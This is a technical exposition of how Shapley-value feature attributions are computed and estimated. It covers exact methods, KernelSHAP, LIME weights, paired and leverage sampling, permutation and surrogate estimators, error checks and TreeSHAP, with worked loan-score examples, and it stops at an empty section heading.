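With this method, Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for networks with up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) coalitions. On a data set with 60 features, or about 10¹⁸ coalitions, they bounded every SHAP value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. They also divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches and computed exact values in 34 seconds, because many coalitions had the same value. But they couldn't get tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 features, so you can't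 reliably predict how long the method will take from the number of features.

In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) found another kind of repetition. Their value function is the expected outcome after an intervention sets the features in a coalition, according to a causal model. If one of those features blocks every causal path from another to the outcome, setting the other makes no difference. Many coalitions therefore share a value, and the running time is proportional to the number of groups of such coalitions. For d features there are between d and 2ᵈ groups, and the number was typically well below 2ᵈ for causal models learned from real data.

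Most users don't need exact values. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that SHAP software almost always approximates, so the running time depends on the approximation method rather than on the hardness of the exact problem. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), which assigns credit to training examples instead of features, shows that some of its exact values have so many digits that writing them down takes exponential time, while computing an answer correct to within 2⁻ⁿ takes only polynomial time.

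Hardness results also exist for approximation, but they concern relative error. Arenas and colleagues proved that, for some very simple logical formulas, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably get within a fixed percentage of a SHAP value, under an assumption nearly as widely held as P ≠ NP. A percentage guarantee is strict when the true value is zero, since the algorithm must then return exactly zero. This can be hard because, if "or x" is added to any formula, the feature x has a SHAP value of zero only if the original formula is always true, which is hard to check.

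A loan applicant does not need such a guarantee, and an answer within one point would be good enough. Averaging marginal contributions over randomly chosen feature orders can provide that. The number of orders needed for one feature depends on the required accuracy and the range of the contributions, not on the number of other features. Arenas and colleagues also proved that deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is hard in the worst case, but sampling can identify the larger one unless the two values are close.

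Approximating Shapley values takes longer when users also want to know how accurate the estimates are. Boetius and colleagues found that one run of an estimator was much faster than their exact method but gave no indication of its error. To measure the spread of the estimates, they ran KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, 100 times at the largest sample size that fitted in memory. On a mushroom data set, the 100 runs took 346 seconds, while their exact method took 25 seconds.

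## KernelSHAP and weighted least squares

KernelSHAP estimates all the SHAP values for a prediction at once by fitting a simple additive model to the values of sampled coalitions. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in the paper that gave SHAP its name. KernelSHAP only needs to run the model being explained on chosen inputs, so it works for any type of model. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a set of coalitions and write each one as a row z of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every known feature.
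2. For each coalition, keep the known features at the applicant's values and copy the absent ones from the background dataset, one row at a time.
3. Run the model on each completed row and average the outputs. This average is the coalition's value, v(S).
4. Fit g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM to these values by weighted least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of the squared errors (v(S) − g(z))².
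5. Read the coefficients φ1 to φM as the SHAP values.

Here M is the number of features. For the loan applicant and the coalition {x1}, with the eight possible applicants as the background dataset, steps 2 and 3 set x1 to 1 in all eight rows and average the scores, which gives 40. By default, KernelSHAP therefore uses the interventional value function and, as Sarpong and Commey note, inherits its assumption that features are independent.

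### The Shapley kernel

The coefficients depend on how much weight each coalition has in step 4. Lundberg and Lee proved that they equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition and a coalition of s features has the weight

k(s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M,s) · s · (M − s) ),

where C(M,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This function is the Shapley kernel. With four features, the weights are ¼, ⅛ and ¼ for coalitions of one, two and three features.

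The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. Any error on either coalition would make the total weighted error infinite, so the fitted model has to match both values exactly: φ0 = v(∅) and φ0 + φ1 + … + φM = v(N). Together, these constraints give efficiency. Lundberg and Lee suggest using them to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) describes a common shortcut, which is to replace the infinite weights with a large number such as 10⁶.

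Comparing two features i and j shows why the other weights work. The total is fixed, so we can improve the fit only by moving credit between features. Moving credit from j to i changes g only for coalitions that contain exactly one of them. These coalitions come in pairs, S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}, where S contains neither feature. At the best fit, moving credit in either direction cannot improve the fit, so φᵢ − φⱼ must equal the weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over these pairs.

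The kernel can also be written as 1/(M · C(M−2, s−1)), where C(M−2, s−1) is the number of possible choices of S when the coalition has s features. Every size of S therefore has the same total weight in the average. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same weighted average. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on the difference between any two attributions and on the sum of all attributions, so they agree on every attribution.

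In the loan example, the coalitions that contain neither the job nor savings are the empty one and {x2}. Adding either feature to the empty coalition gives a value of 40. Adding savings to {x2} gives 50, while adding the job gives 60. The average difference is 5, which matches the difference between the attributions of 15 and 10.

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper.

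### The loan score as a regression

With three features, every coalition except the empty and full ones has a weight of ⅓, so weighted least squares gives the same result as unweighted. The attributions (15, 15, 10) give the following fit.

| Known features | Value v(S) | Fitted g(z) | Error v(S) − g(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| x2 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| x3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
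| x1, x3 | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| x2, x3 | 50 | 55 | −5 |

For each feature, the errors of the coalitions that contain it add up to −10. Because these sums are equal, the fit is the best possible under the constraint. Lowering one attribution slightly would reduce the total squared error, but we would then have to raise another by the same amount, which would cancel the reduction.

Without the constraint on the total, the best-fitting attributions would be 13, 13 and 8, and g would give the applicant a score of 64 instead of 70. Restoring the constraint adds 2 points to each attribution.

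### LIME's weights

LIME fits the same form of model, but its designers chose the weights by hand. Pelegrina and colleagues give the default weight for a coalition of s features as exp(−(M − s)/(0.75·M)). With four features, the two sets of weights are as follows.

| Number of known features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | infinite | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | infinite |
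| LIME kernel | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 |

LIME is designed to approximate the model near the input, so its weights fall as more features go missing. These weights don't produce Shapley values. Fitting the eight loan coalitions with LIME's weights, but without its penalty on large coefficients, gives attributions of 16.1, 16.1 and 10, with a starting value of 26.3. The job and the payment record each get more than 15 because LIME gives more weight to larger coalitions, where the two are more likely to appear together. The attributions and starting value add up to 68.5, although the applicant's score is 70. More sampling wouldn't remove this gap, since the fit already includes every coalition.

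### Where the error comes from

KernelSHAP saves time only if it leaves out most coalitions. By default, the SHAP package samples 2M + 2,048 coalitions, where M is the number of features, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. For 20 features, it covers 2,088 coalitions out of about a million. With 100 background rows, one explanation then takes about 209,000 model calls instead of 105 million. The guide to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, another implementation, gives the same default and encourages users to try other values.

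The basic method draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel. With ten features, the 20 coalitions of size one or nine make up 39% of the draws, though they are only 2% of the coalitions. Because the sampling already accounts for the kernel, each coalition's weight in the regression is the number of times it was drawn. The attributions vary from run to run because the draws are random.

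The background dataset adds an error that more coalitions can't reduce. Suppose the lender supplies only two rows, (1,1,1) and (0,0,0). Their average score is 40 instead of 30, and the attributions are 10, 10 and 10 even with every coalition in the regression. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a k-means summary, which replaces groups of similar rows with their averages, for larger ones. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 rows by default.

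Averaged rows can mislead when the model has thresholds. A quarter of applicants reach the approval score of 50 from the previous section, but the average applicant, (½, ½, ½), scores only 30. An explanation that used this average as its background would therefore start from an approval rate of 0 instead of ¼.

Regularisation is another source of error. The software can add an L1 penalty, which shrinks the regression's coefficients and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Lundberg and Lee found that this improved accuracy in tests on two models, one of which was a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features. But the penalty can also assign zero to a feature with a small real effect. Users can switch it off, set its strength or specify how many features to keep.

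### Bias, variance and when to stop

The regression depends on two averages over coalitions: how often each pair of features appears together, and how large the coalition values are when each feature is present. KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample, which makes it hard to prove that its answers are unbiased, or right on average. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, noticed that the first average follows from the kernel alone. In the loan example, any two features appear together in one sixth of the draws. Covert and Lee's version uses the exact first average and estimates only the second, and they proved that it is unbiased.

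On four data sets, the unbiased version of KernelSHAP needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. In 250 runs on one prediction of a person's income, almost all of the original's error came from variance rather than bias.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. They show that the main part of the original version's error depends on how far the coalition values are from the best additive fit, while the main part of the unbiased version's error depends on the values themselves. In the loan example, the distances are 0 or 5 points, but the values are between 40 and 60. Adding 1,000 points to every applicant's score would make the unbiased version far noisier and leave the original unchanged.

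Covert and Lee also showed how to estimate KernelSHAP's sampling error. Their method computes separate estimates from small batches of coalitions, measures their variance, and scales it down in proportion to the full sample size. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. For the loan applicant, the gap is 5 points, so a 1% threshold requires a standard deviation below 0.05. Halving the threshold takes four times as many samples, so the software can forecast how long a run will take.

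This rule can be too strict when the attributions are nearly equal, because the gap between them is then close to zero. It also takes the coalition values as given, so its confidence intervals don't include errors from the background dataset.

### Paired sampling and the odd part of a game

Covert and Lee's most effective change was to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Without this pairing, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples, about 9 times on average. The *kernelshap* package no longer offers the unpaired option, according to ModelOriented's changelog.

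The loan example shows the benefit of sampling each coalition together with its complement. If the sample consists of {x1}, {x2}, {x3} and {x1, x2}, the regression gives 14, 14 and 12. If it consists of {x1}, {x2} and their complements, the regression gives the exact Shapley values, 15, 15 and 10. The value of {x1} minus that of {x2, x3} is −10 points. In the fitted model, this difference is φ1 − φ2 − φ3, which equals 2·φ1 − 40 because the attributions add up to 40. Setting it to −10 gives φ1 = 15.

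Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S, they are

odd part: (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2,  even part: (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2.

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of the game, because every player's average contribution to an even game is zero. Each order in which players can enter has a reverse, and in an even game a player's contributions in the two orders cancel. If player i enters after the players in S, the value changes from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}). In the reverse order, i enters after everyone outside S ∪ {i}, so the coalition grows from the complement of S ∪ {i} to the complement of S. A coalition and its complement have the same value in an even game, so the value changes from v(S ∪ {i}) to v(S).

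Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired samples, the regression separates into one fit for the odd part and another for the even part, so the even part doesn't affect the attributions. Without pairing, the even part acts as noise. In the loan table, two pairs were enough because each coalition has the same error as its complement, which means all the misfit belongs to the even part.

The same holds for any game without interactions among three or more features, as Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025, provided the sample has enough pairs to determine the coefficients. Higher-order interactions still cause errors. Each pair also takes two evaluations but provides only one observation of the odd part, and Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing doesn't always beat unpaired sampling. In their comparison, with 10,000 evaluations per prediction, pairing did better on every data set.

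### Which coalitions to sample

The kernel determines the weights in the full regression, but KernelSHAP need not sample coalitions in proportion to those weights. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) use leverage scores instead. A leverage score measures how much a regression can depend on a single data point. They proved that, in this regression, a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(M,s), so the scores for each coalition size sum to 1.

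Leverage SHAP is easy to run. It picks a coalition size from 1 to M − 1 uniformly at random, then picks a random coalition of that size. The regression weights correct for the new sampling probabilities. With ten features, coalitions of size one get 11% of the draws, compared with 20% in KernelSHAP, and coalitions of size five get 11%, compared with 7%.

With this sampling and a fixed probability of failure, a number of evaluations proportional to M·log M + M/ε is enough to bring the weighted squared error of the fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. The squared error of the attributions, relative to their squared size, is then at most ε·γ, where γ is the size of what the best additive fit misses relative to what it captures. This bound is therefore weaker for models with strong interactions. Musco and Witter also found that all the regression-based estimators they tested became less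 accurate as γ increased. Chen and colleagues proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself in 2025.

Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree models for eight data sets, where they could compute the true values. With ten evaluations per feature on the Communities data set, the median relative squared error was 0.088 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.016 for the SHAP package's version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. Their square roots put the errors at about 30%, 13% and 10% of the overall size of the attributions. On the California data set, the errors were about 13%, 5% and 1%. Much of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing, which the other two methods use. Pairing cut Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more.

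### How to weight the sample

Using the number of draws as a coalition's weight adds randomness of its own. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace this count with its expected value. If a coalition has probability p of coming up in each of L draws, its expected count is L·p. But the regression includes only the coalitions that came up at least once, and for those the expected count is

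L·p / (1 − (1 − p)^L).

With ten features and 100 draws, each draw is 70 times as likely to select a particular coalition of size one as a particular coalition of size five. But if both appear in the sample, their expected counts are 2.3 and 1.0. Using the kernel weights directly would give the larger coalition far too little influence, since it also represents many similar coalitions that were not sampled.

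Olsen and Jullum also examined the sampling code in version 0.46.0 of the SHAP package. The code includes every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes if the budget allows, and draws the rest at random. With ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions, it includes all 20 coalitions of sizes one and nine. It also includes all those of sizes two and eight once the budget reaches 268. The error drops sharply at such thresholds, so they recommend choosing a budget just above a threshold. They also found that the package didn't pair coalitions containing exactly half the features, and couldn't tell whether this was intentional.

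Pairing these coalitions and correcting the weights gave the same accuracy as the SHAP package with 5% to 50% fewer coalitions. The number needed still varied widely. For a boosted-tree model with ten features, 100 to 500 coalitions gave average errors of 0.01 to 0.1, compared with average attributions of 1.2 to 1.6. A linear model with 20 features needed 2,000 to 300,000 coalitions for errors of 0.003 to 0.01, compared with an average attribution of about 0.75. These experiments used the conditional value function, and stronger correlations between features required more coalitions. In such cases, the SHAP package's default of 2,088 coalitions could be far too small.

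### Adding interactions with OddSHAP

An additive model misses interactions, however well the coalitions are sampled. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, adds some interaction terms to the regression. It represents the game with Fourier terms, each of which equals +1 or −1 depending on whether a coalition contains an even or odd number of the features in some group T. Only odd terms, where T is a single feature, a triple or another odd-sized group, can affect the Shapley values, so OddSHAP can ignore the rest.

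Thirty features still form 4,060 triples, too many to estimate from a small sample. OddSHAP fits boosted trees to the paired coalition values, then keeps the odd-sized interactions that are strongest in those trees. It allows about one term for every ten evaluations. Finally, it solves the constrained regression and divides each interaction's contribution equally among its members.

The table below compares the mean squared errors of OddSHAP and Leverage SHAP, averaged over 30 predictions per data set, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The scale of the model's output differs between rows, so errors should be compared only within a row.

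| Data set | Features | Evaluations | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Images (ViT16) | 16 | 1,705 | 0.000035 | 0.000013 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The improvement is smallest for the two neural networks (the first two rows) and about tenfold for NHANES. With 10,000 evaluations and roughly 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the data sets in the main comparison, and 62 times smaller on Cancer. Adding too many terms made the estimates worse again because the regression began to fit noise.

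OddSHAP needs a reasonably large number of evaluations. With fewer than ten per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees, which don't necessarily converge to the correct values. With a very large number, the regression becomes slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions.

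## Permutation sampling, surrogates and estimation error

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values through a regression. Permutation sampling, which *SVARM-IQ* (2024) credits to a 2009 paper by Castro and colleagues, applies the definition of the Shapley value directly, averaging each feature's marginal contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the features can enter.

1. Draw a random order of the features and start from the empty coalition.
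2. Add the features one at a time in that order, finding the coalition's value after each addition.
3. Record each change in value as the contribution of the feature just added.
4. Repeat with new orders, then average each feature's contributions.

With n features, each order needs only n − 1 new coalition values, because every order starts at v(∅) and ends at v(N).

The estimates are unbiased. Every order is equally likely, so a feature's expected contribution in one pass is its average over all orders, which is its Shapley value. The contributions in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so efficiency holds after a single pass and is not evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

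If a feature's contribution varies between orders with standard deviation σ, its average over m independent orders has a standard error of σ/√m. In the loan-score example, the job adds 10 points if it enters before the payment record and 20 if it enters after. The two cases are equally likely, so the standard deviation is 5 and the standard error is 5/√m, which is 0.5 points after 100 orders and 0.1 after 2,500. The estimate for the payment record has an equal and opposite error, because the two contributions add up to 30 in every order. Savings add 10 points wherever they enter, so their estimate has no error.

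In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove a general version of this result. If a game is a sum of smaller games that share no features, every order gives the features in each smaller game their correct total. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In the previous section, its fit to four coalitions gave savings 12 points instead of 10.

### Pairing an order with its reverse

Suppose we also run each order backwards and average the two passes. The payment record comes before the job in exactly one of them, so the job always gets (10 + 20)/2 = 15. One order and its reverse give all three attributions exactly.

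The SHAP manual notes that averaging a forward and a reverse pass through one ordering gives exact Shapley values for any game without interactions among three or more features, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it. In terms of the interaction coefficients from the section on axioms, a feature's contribution when it enters is its own coefficient plus the coefficient of each pair whose other member is already present. Each other member is present in one pass and absent in the other, so the average includes half of each pair's coefficient, which is the feature's Shapley share.

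The argument fails for larger groups. In the earlier game, which is worth 60 points only when all three features are present, each feature has a Shapley value of 20, but the last one added is credited with all 60. Reversing the order makes the first feature last, so averaging the two passes gives the first and last features 30 points each and the middle one 0. Pairing still reduces the error, since the standard deviation of a feature's estimate is 14 points for one pair and 20 for the average of two independent orders.

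Mayer and Wüthrich illustrate both cases with a five-feature game. One pair of feature orders gave exact values for two features that interact only with each other. The other three features have a more complex interaction, and for one of them the same pair gave 1.48 instead of 0.60. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws did not give exact values even for the first two features, although five features form only 32 coalitions.

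KernelSHAP can still be more accurate for a given number of evaluations. In a ten-feature game, Mayer and Wüthrich found smaller errors from pairs of orders than from the same number of KernelSHAP's coalition pairs. But a pair of orders takes about 20 evaluations and a coalition pair takes two, and after adjusting for this difference they found KernelSHAP more accurate. Pairing also strengthens KernelSHAP's additive regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that the paired version is equivalent to a regression that also includes every two-feature interaction.

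### Stratified sampling

When orders are sampled at random, chance determines how often a feature enters early or late. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by dividing the coalitions into groups, sampling each group separately and combining the averages with known weights. Coalition size is a natural basis for the groups because the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight.

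The job adds 10 points to the empty coalition and 20 to the coalition of both other features. Its contribution varies only for coalitions of size one, where it is 10 or 20. The standard error falls from 5/√m to 2.9/√m if we divide m draws equally among the three sizes, and to 1.7/√m if we use nearly all of them on size one. Sampling more variable groups more heavily is called Neyman allocation.

These draws are inefficient because each requires two coalition values and informs only one feature. SVARM, a family of estimators, estimates a feature's Shapley value as the weighted average value of coalitions with the feature minus that of coalitions without it, so every coalition value informs every feature. For the job, these averages are 55 and 40. The stratified version of SVARM also groups the coalitions by size.

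Reusing values in this way adds noise because coalition values vary more than contributions do. In the loan example, coalition values range from 30 to 70, while contributions range from 10 to 20. In the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, with about 100 evaluations per feature, SVARM had a larger error than permutation sampling in six of eight games. On the Cancer data set, SVARM's mean squared error was about 32 times that of permutation sampling.

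### Control variates and surrogates

A control variate reduces noise by using a quantity that resembles the one of interest and has a known average. We then need to sample only the difference between the two, which varies less. For Shapley values, the control variate can be a second game h, called a surrogate, with Shapley values that are easy to compute. By additivity,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(h) + φᵢ(v − h).

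For the loan applicant, we can use the additive model h from the previous section, which starts at 30 and assigns 13, 13 and 8. The remainder v − h has Shapley values of 2, 2 and 2, and adding these to the model's attributions gives 15, 15 and 10. An estimator that reuses coalition values now works with remainders between −3 and 6 instead of values between 30 and 70.

This surrogate does not reduce the error of permutation sampling. The job's possible contributions change from 10 and 20 to −3 and 7, which are still 5 points either side of their average. To reduce that spread, the surrogate would have to include the interaction between the job and the payment record.

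*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents Regression MSR, a method that learns its surrogate from the sampled coalitions. The surrogate can be any model whose Shapley values are quick to compute, including boosted trees. It approximates the coalition values for one prediction, unlike explainers trained across many inputs.

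A flexible surrogate fits its training coalitions too closely, so its errors on them are smaller than its errors on other coalitions. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts and fit ten surrogates, each on nine parts. They correct each surrogate using the part it was not trained on, then average the results. This makes the estimates unbiased. If the surrogate is linear and the same coalitions are used to fit and correct it, the correction is zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

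They compared the methods on eight data sets with 40 evaluations per feature. The root-mean-square error was 1.2% of the overall size of the attributions for the tree version, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP, 3.0% for KernelSHAP and 3.8% for permutation sampling. On the data sets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which should favour a tree surrogate. However, on the Adult data set, where the model was a neural network, the tree version's squared error was still 31 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's.

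Tree surrogates need enough data to learn from, and with small samples they did worse than KernelSHAP. They also need the correction. In Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark, the uncorrected surrogate's squared error was 1.4 to 12 times that of Regression MSR across all eight games.

### A common formula for the error

Liu and colleagues showed that many of these estimators have the same main error term, whether they take averages or fit regressions. For m sampled coalitions, the mean squared error is approximately

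(1/m) · Var[ (ρᵢ(S)/q(S)) · (v(S) − h(S)) ].

Here ρᵢ(S) is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula, which is positive if S contains feature i and negative otherwise. The probability of drawing S is q(S). Regression MSR uses an explicit surrogate h, while other methods use one implicitly. In KernelSHAP, h is the best additive fit, and in unbiased KernelSHAP it is zero. Stratified averages imply a surrogate that matches the average weighted value in each group.

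The approximation is good once the sample size grows somewhat faster than the number of features, so it applies at realistic sample sizes. The theory must be extended to cover permutation sampling, which draws a whole chain of coalitions at once.

The formula suggests improving the surrogate and drawing coalitions more often where the surrogate is wrong. Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, does both. It uses 20% of the budget for a pilot sample to estimate which coalition sizes have the largest remaining errors, then samples those sizes more heavily.

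EASE was tested on six problems with 16 to 101 players. In two of them, the players were sources of training data instead of features. The simpler version of EASE had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200 evaluations per player. The advantage over Regression MSR was small on the three tabular feature-attribution problems, probably because an additive surrogate already captured most of the variation there.

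### Choosing coalitions one pair at a time

EASE adjusts its sampling once and distinguishes coalitions only by size. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that keeps adjusting its sampling and considers which features a coalition contains. The estimator uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition from those already evaluated and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model treats coalitions as similar if they include and exclude mostly the same features, and it learns how much each feature matters to the similarity.

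Because Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, the process also gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each attribution. ShapleyOG next evaluates the coalition and complement that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, then updates the process and repeats.

An earlier method, ShaplEIG, took up to 23 hours for one run of 2,048 evaluations. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of the game, as OddSHAP does, and refits the process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. These and other changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

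Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six other estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 features. They used 30 predictions per game and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The table shows typical errors for six of the games after 2,048 evaluations, as percentages of the overall size of the attributions.

| Game | Features | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | Regression MSR | Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP | Permutation | SVARM |
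|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires | 13 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 31 | 9.2 |
| Film reviews | 14 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Images (ViT) | 16 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 11 | 13 | 8.7 |
| Credit | 20 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Bankruptcy | 64 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 13 | 3.5 | 21 | 11 | 24 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 15 | 4.0 | 13 | 9.6 | 49 |

ShapleyOG had the best average rank at every budget, but Leverage SHAP was more accurate on forest fires and Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on film reviews. Regression MSR did badly in the two largest games, where 2,048 evaluations are only 20 to 32 per feature. KernelSHAP ran without paired sampling, which probably explains part of its gap from Leverage SHAP.

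The number of evaluations affects estimation error as much as the choice of method does. On the Crime dataset, increasing it from 256 to 8,192 cut ShapleyOG's error from 8.4% to 0.7% and OddSHAP's from 26% to 1.2%.

ShapleyOG's own calculations add less than a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, but about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 in the larger games. If one coalition value takes a hundredth of a second to compute, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate on average for the same total time.

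### Checking whether an estimate is good enough

In permutation sampling, the standard error of a feature's estimate is the standard deviation of its recorded contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. With enough orders the error is approximately normal, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors covers the Shapley value about 95% of the time. For the job, 97 unpaired orders give an interval of plus or minus one point. If the orders come in pairs, each pair counts as one observation.

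With very small samples, the standard error can understate the actual error. In the 60-point game, two random pairs have the same feature in the middle a third of the time. Both pairs then give attributions of 30, 0 and 30, so the calculated standard error is zero, although every attribution is wrong by at least 10 points.

KernelSHAP users can estimate sampling error with Covert and Lee's batch method or a formula derived by Mayer and Wüthrich. In a four-feature test, the formula's estimates closely matched the spread of results across 1,000 repeated runs, even with only 256 draws per run.

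Users who care mainly about the top-ranked features should test the differences between them. The errors of two features can be strongly related, so it is safer to calculate the difference within each order than to compare two separate confidence intervals. In each order, the job contributes either 0 or 10 points more than savings, with an average of 5. After 25 orders, the standard error of this difference is 1 point, small enough to rank the job higher. The difference between the job and the payment record is either +10 or −10, with an average of zero. These two features are tied, so repeated runs will keep swapping them.

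None of these checks covers the error from a small background dataset. Shapley values are additive, so the attributions for a background of B rows are the average of B sets of attributions, each with one row as the baseline. The spread of these single-row attributions gives the standard error.

In the loan example, the job's single-row attribution is 0 if the background row has a steady job, 40 if it has a clean payment record but no steady job, and 20 if it has neither. Across rows, the average is 15 and the standard deviation is 16.6. With 100 random rows, the standard error is 1.7 points, more than three times the error from 100 random orders. Pairing the orders doesn't reduce this error, and repeating the run with the same rows doesn't reveal it. To detect it, users need to draw a new background dataset or calculate the spread across rows.

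Drawing a new order and a new row for each pass reduces this error without requiring more model calls. Running 100 orders on the same 100 rows takes about 20,000 calls if the software doesn't store repeated results, and the combined standard error is 1.7 points. The same number of calls allows about 6,700 passes of the new design, which lowers the standard error to 0.24 points. The spread of the results across those passes measures both errors together. The attributions then add up to the prediction minus the average score of the rows drawn, which will be close to 40 points but rarely exactly 40.

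## How TreeSHAP computes values for tree ensembles

A decision tree applies yes/no tests to single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A boosted ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, computes Shapley values for such models without sampling coalitions, so its results don't vary from run to run. The values are exact for one way of handling absent features, which uses the number of training rows that reached each node.

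Shapley values are additive, so TreeSHAP can explain one tree at a time and add up the results. A tree is also a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the case reaches it and zero otherwise. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, so all other features are null players in that leaf's game. In a tree of depth 10, each leaf's game therefore has at most ten players, even if the model has thousands of features.

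The loan-score model can be written as an ensemble of two trees plus a constant of 10. One tree splits on savings and adds 20 if the applicant has them. The other splits on whether the applicant has a steady job and, if so, on whether their payment record is clean. It adds 40 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data contain 800 applicants. Of these, 400 have a steady job, and 200 of those 400 also have a clean payment record.

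### Following one coalition

To find a coalition's value, we start at the top of the tree. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, we take the branch that matches the applicant's value. If the feature is not in the coalition, we follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows at that node.

For the applicant with all three features, consider the coalition that contains only the payment record. Because the job is absent, half the weight goes to the leaf for applicants without a job, whose value is 0. The other half goes to the payment-record split, where the applicant's clean record leads to a leaf with value 40. The coalition's value is the weighted average, 20. The same procedure gives 10 for the empty coalition, 20 for the job alone and 40 for both, so each feature's Shapley value in this tree is 15. The savings tree adds 10 for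 savings, so the values for the ensemble are again 15 for the job, 15 for the payment record and 10 for savings.

Repeating this for every coalition takes O(TL·2ᴹ) time, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features.

### Following all coalitions at once

TreeSHAP sends every coalition down the tree together. For each feature on the current path, it stores two fractions:

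- o is 1 if the applicant's answers follow the path and 0 if they leave it. This is the share of the coalition's weight that continues when the feature is known.
- z is the share of training rows that continue, which applies when the feature is absent.

A coalition's weight at a leaf is the product of o for each known feature and z for each absent one. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the algorithm keeps a list w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, with one entry for each number of known features, instead of adding all the products into a single total.

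A step called EXTEND updates the list when the path reaches a new feature. If the path now has d features, the update is

new wₖ = z · (d − k)/(d + 1) · wₖ + o · k/(d + 1) · wₖ₋₁

The first term covers coalitions without the new feature, and the second covers those with it. The factors containing d build up the factorials in the Shapley formula one feature at a time.

UNWIND reverses EXTEND for any chosen feature. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature i in turn, which leaves the correctly weighted coalitions of the other features. The leaf then adds this amount to the feature's SHAP value:

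(sum of the remaining weights) · (oᵢ − zᵢ) · (leaf value)

The algorithm also needs UNWIND when a tree splits on the same feature twice. It removes the feature's old entry, multiplies that entry's fractions by those of the new split, and adds the updated entry back, so that the feature still counts as one player.

### One leaf by hand

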